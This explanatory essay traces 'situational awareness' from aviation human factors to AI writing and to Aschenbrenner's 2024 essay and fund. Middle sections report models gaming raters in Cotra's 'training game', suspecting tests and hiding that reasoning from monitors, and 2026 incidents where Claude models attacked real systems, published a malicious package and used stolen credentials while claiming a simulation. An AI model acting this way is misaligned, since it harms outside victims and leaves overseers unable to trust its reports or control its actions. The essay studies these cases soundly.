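# "Situational awareness" in writing about AI: where the term came from and what it means

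## Where does the phrase come from, and what does it mean for pilots?

"Situational awareness" is a phrase from aviation that writers on artificial intelligence also use in two other senses. Three invented sentences illustrate the aviation sense and then the two AI senses: "The pilot lost situational awareness in the cloud." "The model has enough situational awareness to guess that this is a test." "Hardly anyone in the ministry has situational awareness about AI."

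The sentence about the pilot uses the human-factors sense, which is a person's ability to perceive and understand a changing environment and project its near future. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. The sentence about the model uses the model sense, which is an AI model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra defined the phrase along these lines in 2022. The ministry lacks awareness in the AI-progress sense, which is a grasp of how fast AI is advancing and what is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the phrase this way in the title of a 2024 essay.

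A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next, so it can answer questions and follow written instructions. Its developers adjust it using large amounts of text and feedback on its answers (training), test its abilities and behavior (evaluation), and then put it to use (deployment).

### The idea and the words

Airmen valued situational awareness as a skill long before anyone published a definition of it. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose definition became the standard one, wrote in 1995 that air crews had valued the skill as far back as the First World War, citing a 1986 work by Press. Some later accounts say the term itself is that old, which Endsley's remark does not support. Others say US Air Force fighter crews brought the phrase home from Korea and Vietnam. This is plausible, since pilots use terms in speech long before they publish them, but it is hearsay.

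The earliest printed definition of situational awareness found so far is from 1982. Fracker's *A Theory of Situation Assessment* (1988) quotes it from Tolk and Keether, who describe the ability to picture where "both Red and Blue aircraft and surface threats" are now and where they will be. Red is the enemy and Blue is one's own side. *Situation Awareness* (1994), by Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues, records another definition from 1985, by Morishige and Retelle, which refers to "conditions and threats in the immediate surroundings". Both definitions seem to be written for combat pilots. An older one may well exist in a squadron manual or a contractor's report.

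A rival account credits engineers at the Douglas Aircraft Company with coining the phrase while designing "situation displays", screens that merged several cockpit instruments into one picture. The displays may have helped popularize the phrase. But the early printed use cited for this account, a description of a touch-screen navigation display, dates from 1983, a year after Tolk and Keether used the phrase in print.

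The phrase seems to have spread quickly after that. AGARD's *Situation Awareness* (1996), the proceedings of a symposium that NATO's aerospace research group held in Brussels, puts the start of common usage "probably in the mid eighties". That date fits Code7700's *1984 v1 engine fail*, a memoir in which the Air Force pilot James Albright recalls learning the term around the time he became an instructor. By the early 1990s, the Air Force chief of staff's worries about situational awareness had led the service's Armstrong Laboratory to form a research team. Vidulich and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers for this team, and had no doubt that the concept came from pilots and that scientists took it up later.

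Airlines had their own reason to care about situational awareness, because automation was changing the pilot's job. According to Adams and Pew's 1990 paper *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, written as part of a NASA project, a conventional airliner cockpit could have up to 400 gauges and instruments. The new "glass cockpits" replaced them with half a dozen screens and handed much of the flying to computers. Pilots had less to do, and some complained that they had less idea of what was happening. One pilot said around that time that the old workload was high "but you were always aware of what's going on".

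### Perception, comprehension, projection

Endsley's 1988 definition divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some stretch of time and space, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

For example, a pilot might be descending through 3,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute, over ground that is 2,000 feet above sea level. Perception is reading the altimeter and the rate of descent, and noticing the height of the terrain on the chart. Comprehension is realising that the altimeter measures height above sea level, so the aircraft is only 1,000 feet above the ground and getting closer. Projection is working out that the aircraft will hit the ground in 40 seconds if it keeps descending at the same rate.

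Each level can fail even when the ones below it succeed. A pilot who never looks at the rate of descent may believe the aircraft is holding its altitude. Another reads every instrument correctly but mistakes 3,000 feet for the height above the ground, and thinks there are two minutes left. A third understands how high the aircraft is above the ground but forgets that the land ahead is rising. A ridge at 2,500 feet could cut the time left from 40 seconds to 20.

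Most failures of situational awareness seem to start with perception, the lowest level. In a 1996 study, Debra Jones and Endsley sorted errors of awareness from reports to a US aviation safety database and placed 76% of them at this level, meaning that the pilot had missed the information, misread it or never had it. The figure covers only errors that people reported and analysts could classify. It also probably understates problems at the higher levels a little, because a pilot who never noticed a descent had no chance to misjudge what it meant. Still, it suggests that an alarm or a better display will often help more than a lesson in reasoning.

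Short-term memory holds about seven items, too few for a pilot to keep the whole situation in mind. According to Fracker, pilots instead sample a few cues and match them to patterns in long-term memory, which psychologists call schemata. The matching pattern supplies the rest. An expert who recognises an approach going wrong understands more or less at once what it means and how it will probably end, so the three levels need not happen in sequence. A novice has few patterns to draw on and has to assemble the picture piece by piece, which takes far more working memory.

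The drawback is that a pilot can recognise the wrong pattern, especially if earlier events have brought it to mind. Adams and Pew describe a crash at Detroit in which air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps, the wing surfaces that give extra lift at take-off. Confusion over the taxiway and a change of runway direction then distracted them, and they never went back to the checklist. They had also received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft struggled to climb, they thought windshear was the cause and responded to that. Adams and Pew note that, with the right handling, the aircraft could have got airborne even without flaps.

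### Stopping the simulator

Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure awareness. Researchers first work out what a pilot needs to know at each of the three levels for a given task, and write questions about it. The pilot then flies the task in a simulator. At some point the simulation freezes, and the pilot answers questions that a computer selects at random. For the descending aircraft, these might cover its altitude, its height above the ground, and the time left before it reaches the ground. The pilot is scored on how close the answers are to the values recorded by the simulator, which in this case are 3,000 feet, 1,000 feet, and 40 seconds. The flight then resumes.

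Asking pilots how aware they felt, the obvious alternative, may be unreliable because people who have missed something usually don't know it. In one study in AGARD's proceedings, the ratings fighter pilots gave themselves did not correlate with those from their supervisors and peers.

SAGAT has its own difficulties. In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), the proceedings of a conference in Florida, the psychologist Richard Pew says he likes the method but describes two common doubts about it. The freeze may disrupt the flying, and pilots who expect questions may start memorising their instruments, so that the test measures an alertness they would not have on an ordinary day. Endsley had tested for disruption by leaving a quarter of the trials free of questions and comparing performance, and found no significant difference. That comparison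 does little to address the second doubt, because pilots who know that questions may come can prepare for them on every trial, including those without questions.

Pew also points out that random questions measure a pilot's general level of awareness but cannot show what the pilot knew at one critical moment. To test that, he prefers to stage an unexpected event and see how the pilot responds. In an experiment by Busquets and colleagues, pilots in a simulator were approaching one of two runways while a second aircraft headed for the other. Just before the final approach, the second aircraft swerved towards the pilot's own runway. The researchers timed how long the pilot took to react, without stopping the flight or asking any questions. But a slow reaction could come from something other than poor awareness, so the scenario has to be one where experts would agree that little else could explain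 it.

Pew describes two standards for judging what a pilot knows. The ideal is everything that experts working at leisure would say the pilot should know. The achievable standard is what a person with well-designed instruments could have known at the time. Training may help pilots who fall short of the achievable standard, but if that standard itself falls well short of the ideal, the place to look is the design of the cockpit.

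### A term in dispute from the start

Researchers had a way to measure situational awareness before they agreed on a definition. In her paper for Vidulich and colleagues, Cynthia Dominguez, an Air Force captain, tabulated fifteen definitions from the literature. She remarked drily that everyone accepted the concept as important but nobody would accept anyone else's definition. Some of the definitions cover only threats, others include the state of the engines or whether the pilot or autopilot is in charge, and two mention consciousness.

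Five of the fifteen definitions describe an ability. Dominguez found that people used the phrase both for something a pilot has or lacks, like "the right stuff", and for a state of mind that comes and goes within a single flight. A gifted pilot who has not slept may have the ability but not the state. An air force choosing recruits wants to know about the ability, while an investigator wants to know what the pilot was thinking at a particular minute. Dominguez left ability out of her own definition because of this ambiguity. In her definition, the pilot continuously extracts information from the environment, combines it with existing knowledge to form a picture, and uses that picture to guide where to look next.

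That wording covers both the process of becoming aware and its product, which Adams and Pew had distinguished. They described the product as "having the right kind of information in one's head when needed". They thought the process and the product shaped each other, since what pilots already know determines what they notice. Endsley uses "situation awareness" only for the product and calls the process "situation assessment". AGARD's reviewer reports that when researchers asked pilots for a definition, one of the most frequent answers was "building the big picture".

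The psychologist John Flach made a more damaging criticism in a 1995 issue of the journal *Human Factors*, where he warned that explaining errors by a loss of situation awareness can be circular. People say a crew did the wrong thing because it had lost situation awareness, but their evidence for the loss is that the crew did the wrong thing. Charles Billings took up the point in his commentary for Garland and Endsley's volume, where he complained that the concept was "too neat, too holistic and too seductive". He argued that diverted attention, faulty spatial perception or a lack of time to gather data can cause an accident, but an abstraction like situation awareness cannot.

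The Detroit crash supports his view. Saying that the crew lost situation awareness is true but nearly useless. The interrupted checklist and the windshear warning explain the accident, and an airline could do something about them.

Endsley answers, in the theory she published in the same issue of *Human Factors*, that awareness, decisions and performance are separate. Awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A pilot with perfect awareness may still choose badly or mishandle the controls, and one with very little may still avoid a bad outcome. Researchers can therefore measure awareness without looking at the outcome, as SAGAT does, and then test whether it predicts performance. The theory is not circular, because this test could count against it.

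This seems right for the laboratory, but it applies much less to accident reports, where nobody paused the flight to question the crew and investigators have to work backwards from the wreckage. They can sometimes avoid circular reasoning by using independent evidence, such as a voice recording in which the crew discuss the wrong altitude. Without such evidence, "loss of situation awareness" only labels what happened and doesn't explain it. Endsley's levels help somewhat even here, because an investigator who has to say whether the crew failed to see, understand or anticipate something is already close to identifying the specific causes that Billings wanted.

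The term is spelled two ways, with no difference in meaning. Researchers tend to write "situation awareness" and the aviation industry "situational awareness". But the researchers Adams and Pew wrote "situational", as did Dominguez, in a volume with "situation" on its cover. AGARD's proceedings have one form on the title page and the other at the head of the executive summary. Writers on AI have mostly settled on "situational awareness".

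## How did it become a term for what an AI model knows about itself?

In a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed "strategic awareness" as one of the properties he thought a dangerous system would have. A system has it if it plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it could gain from power over people and its environment. A chess program lacks it because its plans involve only the board. Carlsmith's term leaves out much of what people now mean by situational awareness. A model could know that it is a language model, which company trained it and that it is probably being tested, without understanding what power would do for it.

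Later papers cite Cotra's July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* as their source for "situational awareness". She uses the phrase for "a cluster of skills" that includes making predictions about yourself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the forces that shaped you, and knowing where you stand relative to others who may have power over you.

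Cotra cites no source where she defines the phrase, so that passage is no evidence that she took it from human-factors research. By 2022 the phrase was common enough that she could have picked it up almost anywhere. The two ideas also differ in what the awareness is about. Cotra's model has to work out what it is, whereas Endsley's pilot can take being a pilot for granted and has to keep track of the aircraft and the ground.

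Cotra describes a spectrum of situational awareness. Computer-controlled characters in video games are at the bottom and show no awareness of a world outside the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had information about language models and OpenAI, and with the right prompt it would say that OpenAI had trained it. But it could not reliably predict text describing its own design and training, so Cotra thought it had little situational awareness. Laboratory mice may understand that humans control their surroundings, but they have no concept of an experiment. Dogs seem to understand that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren make subtler inferences about their teachers.

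Position on this scale can't depend only on the amount of knowledge, because GPT-3 was trained on more information about AI than a dog has about dog training. A dog knows very little about its position, but it acts on what it knows.

### Playing the training game

Cotra's imaginary model, Alex, has more situational awareness than the schoolchildren. A fictional company called Magma trains it to do a scientist's computer work. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marking. Alex would hardly need brilliant insight to reach this level, because its training text describes machine learning at length, its human raters want it to know what it is so that it can be a better assistant, and some of its tasks consist of designing and training other models. Cotra expects "I am a machine learning model" to be about as obvious to Alex as the fact that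 dropped objects fall. Magma could try to censor all the clues, but Alex would then lose much of its commercial value.

The danger comes from how Magma trains Alex. People rate its behavior, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever gets higher ratings (its reward). If a rater believes something false, agreeing will score better than telling the truth. Cotra asks the reader to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get higher ratings by keeping quiet about it. A model that understands its raters can look for every case like this and do whatever gets the highest rating, even when the raters intended something else, which Cotra calls "playing the training game".

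She argues that obvious fixes only change what Alex benefits from learning. If Magma hires more careful raters, Alex benefits from learning how to fool them. If Magma sets traps, meaning artificial situations that tempt Alex to misbehave so that Magma can penalise it, Alex benefits from working out how likely a given situation is to be a trap. Much of the later worry about models that recognise tests already appears in this example.

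A model that knows how it is graded can aim at the grade, but it can also be honest, just as a student who knows the professor's politics can still write an honest essay. Cotra argues that training gives the model no reason to be honest, because honesty can at best score as well as gaming the ratings, and it scores worse as soon as the raters make one exploitable mistake. Some people had suggested to her that training might favor honesty anyway, because honesty is a simpler strategy to learn, but she wasn't persuaded. Situational awareness doesn't settle that disagreement, which is about what training rewards and how models learn. Her forecast of an AI takeover also assumes that companies race ahead with only basic precautions, which she adopted as a starting point for discussion, not as a prediction.

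### Knowing that a fact is about you

In August 2022 the AI researcher Richard Ngo borrowed the term from Cotra, whom he credited, and defined it more precisely as the skill of identifying which pieces of abstract knowledge are relevant to the model's own context and applying them to the task at hand. He kept this idea in a later paper with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The skill is useful because a model that knows language models make arithmetic mistakes, and that it is a language model, has a reason to check its sums. Ngo expected the same skill to let a model notice that a paper about how raters score language models is also relevant to it, and he saw no easy way to get a model that would do the first but not the second.

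*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defined situational awareness by three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It can recognise which of these stages it is in. It also knows that these facts apply to itself, which philosophers call self-locating knowledge.

The paper explains self-locating knowledge with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns some facts about Brad Pitt but doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that the actor must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. Similarly, a model could know exactly how a certain kind of model might cheat on a safety test but never cheat, because it hasn't realized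 that it is that kind of model.

This standard is much stricter than Cotra's. The dog in her example, which she credited with some situational awareness, would have none under these conditions. A chatbot that knows what it is but has only a layman's idea of how engineers build it would also fail, because the first condition requires roughly what a machine learning engineer knows.

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues thought that models like GPT-3, before any training as assistants, did not meet the second or third condition. They therefore tested a more basic ability, which they called out-of-context reasoning. This means using facts learned in training that the prompt does not state. They invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", but included no examples of Pangolin answering anything. Then they asked, in English, how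 Pangolin would reply to a question about the weather, and the model had to answer in German to pass.

At first this failed. The researchers trained the largest version of GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description, and it did the right thing at most 6% of the time, against 2% for the same model without the extra training. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), the score rose to 17%. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, so the difference was mostly in acting on them. The task was harder when the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, and the best score was 9%.

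Another of their experiments looks a little like Cotra's training game. The researchers asked a model to write film reviews as Pangolin, and rewarded it with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. A model that had read about Pangolin was soon replying in German 88% of the time. It earned almost ten times the reward of a model that hadn't, which never discovered the reward for German. But the first model had read only that Pangolin speaks German, and nothing about points, so it found the reward by playing its part, without having to work out how the graders think.

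The experiments showed that a model can act on a description it read during training, even when that description is not in the prompt, and that larger models were better at this. They did not address Brad Pitt's problem, because the prompt told the model which chatbot to imitate. Berglund and colleagues said that even a perfect score would not show a dangerous degree of situational awareness.

A broader test followed in 2024, when Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, with over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model to recognise text that it wrote or to predict its own behavior. Others give instructions that it can follow only if it knows what it is. In one category the model has to say whether a prompt, such as "can u fix the spelling in this email to my landlord" (an invented example), comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested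 beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores, so the questions seem to measure something beyond it.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, draw on both of these papers and divide situational awareness into five levels:

1. Self-recognition: the system can identify itself as an AI or a language model.
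2. Context recognition: it can tell apart the settings it operates in, such as evaluation and deployment.
3. Training awareness: it understands properties of its own training, including the rewards.
4. Strategic awareness: it reasons about what its outputs will mean for its future existence, modification or deployment.
5. Self-modeling: it predicts its own behavior and reasons about its own limitations.

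Level 4 has the same name as Carlsmith's property, but it is about the system's own fate, while his was about power in general. Sahoo and colleagues think current leading models are solidly at level 1 and starting to reach level 2. They also think each level builds on the ones below, which is doubtful because a model could understand its training in great detail and still be very bad at telling a test from real use.

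Their main argument is that any improvement in a model's logical reasoning will also improve its reasoning about itself, because the rules of logic are the same for every subject. That may be broadly right, but good rules are not enough, as one of their own examples shows. In it, a model reasons that safety evaluations involve increasingly sensitive questions and this conversation does too, so it is probably a safety evaluation. They call this a syllogism, but it isn't a valid one, because many ordinary users also work their way up to a sensitive question.

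### Suspecting a test

Recent writers often use "situational awareness" to mean only evaluation awareness, which is whether a model can tell, or suspects, that it is being tested. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) opens by calling Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 the most situationally aware of Anthropic's recent models, then gives figures on how often Mythos 5.2 treats its situation as a test. This narrower use is understandable, because a company that relies on safety tests needs to know whether its model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, and has less reason to care whether the model can describe its own architecture.

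A model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers, is the easiest evidence to collect. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their chain of thought about being in a test, and calls this "verbalized" evaluation awareness. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing such thoughts. Sahoo and colleagues add that training could make the concealment worse, since penalizing a model for mentioning the test may teach it only to stop mentioning it.

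Anthropic has therefore also looked inside its models. As cheema recounts, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2's behavior, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema wanted to know whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, and by how much, but could find little about this. This seems the right question, because suspecting a test is not a problem if the model would act the same way anyway.

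*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, treats evaluation awareness as part of a wider concern that monitors are losing track of what models are doing. In 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

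A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is. Every one of those runs was also a test, so the figure cannot show how well the model tells tests from real use. That also depends on how often it has the same thought when a real person is asking for help. If it does so in 90% of real conversations, then in an equal mix of tests and real conversations its suspicion would be right only about 52% of the time. If it does so in 2% of real conversations, its suspicion would be right 98% of the time. Both models would score 96% on AISI's test, but only the second would have much situational awareness.

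### Mistaking the real world for a test

Several Claude models made the opposite mistake in 2026, with worse consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, describes four incidents. In each, a model was doing a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the setup and the internet was open. The models broke into real systems.

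Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that it was in a simulation.

The instructions had told Mythos 5 that the system wasn't real, which partly excuses its mistake, but there was strong evidence that they were wrong. The model was able to recognise this evidence. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the failure biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Its researchers also changed the evidence at chosen points in the transcript and re-ran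 the model from there, which is somewhat like pausing a flight simulator to question the pilot. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but they barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable.

Mythos 5 may not have actually believed that its targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but by September it regretted relying on the models' own statements for this. When Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes remarked that its next step would work either way, and an examination of its internal states gave weak evidence that it was less sure than it claimed. AISI found much the same after Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test in July. *Alignment Investigation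 of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of that test, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions less often, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so a repeat like this can't show whether they would have recognized that they were on the real internet.

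In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was a replica of the entire internet. The model later realised its mistake and called off the attack, but in most of Anthropic's re-runs it carried on.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise and the model could reach it over the network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its error was about permission, which the conditions set by Berglund and colleagues don't cover. A model could know exactly how its developers built it, and that it was in a test, and still not know which computers it was allowed to attack.

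## What did Aschenbrenner mean by it in his 2024 essay?

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He believes the real reason was a memo he wrote criticising the company's security, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*.

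Two months later he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay. In it he compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, its 2023 model, to a smart high-school student. Between the two, developers used far more computing power and found algorithms that made better use of it. He extends both trends and expects another jump of the same size by 2027, which makes it "strikingly plausible" that AI will then be able to do an AI researcher's job. He treats this as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hundreds of millions of copies could do a decade of research in a year or less, which would lead to systems far smarter than people, and nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. He says the AI labs guard their secrets so badly that they are practically giving them to China, and he thinks the free world's survival depends on staying ahead. He expects the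 US government to step in with its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### The few hundred

In the essay's title, "situational awareness" means people's understanding of where AI is heading. Aschenbrenner writes in the introduction that "perhaps a few hundred people" have it, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, and he includes himself. He says that others called them crazy, but that they foresaw the advances of the past few years because they "trusted the trendlines". He contrasts them with pundits who insist that a language model is only predicting the next word.

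Aschenbrenner also uses the phrase in the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, where he again counts a few hundred people, this time as those who "realize what's about to hit us". But in the chapter on trends, he writes that situational awareness about AI "isn't actually that hard" for anyone who follows the trends. So few people have it, but it doesn't depend on secret information. He says he used public information, general knowledge of the field, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip.

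Aschenbrenner's use of the term is much closer to Endsley's pilot than to Cotra's model. He reads the figures on computing power, works out what they mean for a model's abilities and projects the result, which matches Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. But he projects years ahead rather than seconds, which makes his awareness much harder to check. Researchers can compare a pilot's projections with a flight simulator's record, but nobody could yet check Aschenbrenner's projections for 2027 when the essay came out in June 2024.

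A pilot's prediction doesn't move the ground, but over years a forecast about AI can also change what it predicts, because investors and governments can read it and act on it. Goldman thinks Aschenbrenner wanted his essay to have this effect. She compares it to the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to alert US leaders to the Soviet threat.

### Where did he get the phrase?

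Goldman says Aschenbrenner borrowed a phrase already familiar in AI circles, where it usually referred to models, and used it to mean something else entirely. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, instead traces the title to the term's military and business use, where it means understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan. Aschenbrenner himself doesn't explain the title in the introduction or the closing chapter.

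He almost certainly knew that the phrase was also used for AI models. He had spent a year on OpenAI's alignment team, and he thanks Jan Leike, who co-led it, for discussions that shaped the essay. Yet he never uses the phrase for models in his chapter on alignment, *IIIc. Superalignment*, even when he worries that they will "learn to behave nicely when humans are looking" and misbehave when nobody is. A model would need situational awareness in Cotra's sense to change its behavior in this way.

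Aschenbrenner knew the phrase was applied to AI models, but he didn't necessarily take his title from that meaning, since the phrase was in general use long before. The title could also be a pun on the idea that models were becoming aware of their situation while most people were not aware of theirs, but he never says so.

### What the title takes for granted

When Aschenbrenner says that a few hundred people are aware of what is coming, he implies that it is coming, because people can only be aware of things that are true. If a train is on time, someone can believe that it is late but can't be aware that it is. Aschenbrenner spends most of the essay arguing for his forecast, but his title presupposes that it is true and makes anyone who disagrees look like someone who hasn't noticed.

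Aschenbrenner is more careful in the text. When he introduces the few hundred people, he says it "remains to be seen" whether they are right about the next few years, and near the end he says he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. But they can only have situational awareness if they are right, so we don't yet know whether they have it.

The title can be read more modestly, as awareness of the trends up to 2024 and of the possibility that they would continue. On this reading he has a good case, because the trends were public and even well-informed people kept underestimating them. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well models would do a year later on MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions. The best score rose from about 5% to 50% in that year, well above the upper end of the forecasts. In January 2023, after an OpenAI model got a D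 on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later.

However, the modest reading doesn't fit the closing chapter, where the few hundred understand what is "about to" happen, and it covers only part of what the essay predicts. Aschenbrenner says his forecast for 2027 only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph", but by his own figures it requires slightly more. He estimates that growth in computing power and better algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year. Together that is a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years, while he forecasts a jump of 100,000. The remaining factor of ten has to come from faster growth than the trend, such as from the $100 billion computing cluster he thought plausible by the end of 2027. He also relies on "unhobbling", his term for fixing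 obvious limitations, for instance by giving a chatbot tools, and he leaves this off the graph.

His critics in 2024 mostly challenged the forecast. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Lee (2024) wrote in *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"* that he did not expect an explosion of AI research this decade, or perhaps ever. The New Atlantis takes the forecast seriously but objects that Aschenbrenner narrows "general intelligence" to success at things like exams and programming.

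Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a summary published the same month as the essay, added that he was an AI investor and so not disinterested. It also reported that most experts did not then expect AGI to grow out of language models. Aschenbrenner could reply that he would expect this if only a few hundred people understood. But that reply gives a reason to doubt the title, because it treats disagreement as evidence for his view. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had written up what was already common wisdom inside the leading labs. This supports his claim that the insiders believed it, but those few hundred people work for the same few companies and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

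The forecasts about AI's abilities have held up well. In autumn 2025, the newsletter AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* found that none of the essay's predictions based on trendlines looked particularly wrong. Models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Nvidia's share price had kept rising. The reviewer was less sure about the gains from larger models and about agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. GPT-4.5, a larger model that should have continued the trend, had been underwhelming, and most of the progress had come from unhobbling, such as training models to reason before they answer. Agents still mostly failed when left to work on the internet. They have improved enormously since then, and now often complete programming work that would take an expert a day or longer.

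*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that Aschenbrenner calls himself a believer in the private sector and, three pages later, calls for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Nothing like that has happened so far, but he forecast it for 2027 or 2028, so it still could.

A person can accept the trends Aschenbrenner describes without accepting his politics. AGI Friday's reviewer does roughly this, arguing that a race with China makes it less likely that anyone will keep control of the technology. Aschenbrenner gives the "doomers", who think AI will probably destroy humanity, a lot of credit for seeing AGI coming early, but he calls their proposals naive and unworkable. So either the doomers have situational awareness and it doesn't lead to his conclusions, or having it means agreeing with him about more than how fast AI is advancing.

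### The fund

Announcing the essay on his website, Aschenbrenner wrote that "virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". Around the same time he launched an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on that view. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Goldman. Son (2026) reported for CNBC, in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, that in July 2026 it peaked at $45 billion and then lost most of that in days.

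Roytburg (2026) writes in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund had reportedly borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital behind its bets on companies that make memory chips or run data centers. With three borrowed dollars for each dollar of capital, a 25% fall in the shares wipes out the capital, and some of these shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it. His banks demanded more collateral, and he sold most of the fund's public holdings at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm.

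Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, a November 2026 article based on Financial Times reporting, gives the latest reported size as just over $10 billion, mostly in private investments. It puts the size before the crisis at more than $20 billion, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's $45 billion unless the two figures measure different things.

Son writes that the collapse showed the limits of Aschenbrenner's vision. It did show that he had misjudged how much risk the fund could bear, but it is weak evidence about the essay. Endsley's distinction between awareness and performance applies here too, because someone can understand where AI is going and still borrow too much. The shares fell because investors doubted that the spending on AI would pay off, and he couldn't afford to wait and see whether they were wrong. His earlier gains were also weak evidence, since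 chip makers can do very well for years without anyone building AGI.

In financial news, the phrase is now often the name of a company, as in the Hedgeweek headline *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

### Governments

LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish much of their work, has a wiki entry that separates the two AI senses. The entry quotes Cotra's definition, then says people use the phrase both for "the awareness that AIs have about their situation" and for "the awareness that relevant human decision-making bodies have about the AI situation". It gives Aschenbrenner's essay as an example of the second.

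The distinction is useful, but the example only partly fits it. In the essay, individuals have situational awareness, while the US government still has to "wake from its slumber". Goldman likewise takes Aschenbrenner to mean that governments and investors need to recognise how soon AGI might arrive. Both descriptions fit what he hoped the essay would achieve better than they fit the people he credited with awareness. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, so it did reach some of its intended readers.

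The phrase can also have a more modest meaning when applied to a government. A ministry that wants situational awareness of AI might want to know how many chips companies are buying, what the newest models can do, and whether any models have been stolen. This use doesn't assume Aschenbrenner's forecast, because an official who expected progress to stall would have reason to ask the same questions. It also doesn't specify who has to be aware, so it isn't clear that a ministry has situational awareness if one analyst follows every new model but the minister never reads the analyst's memos.

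## Is it the same as self-awareness, sentience or consciousness?

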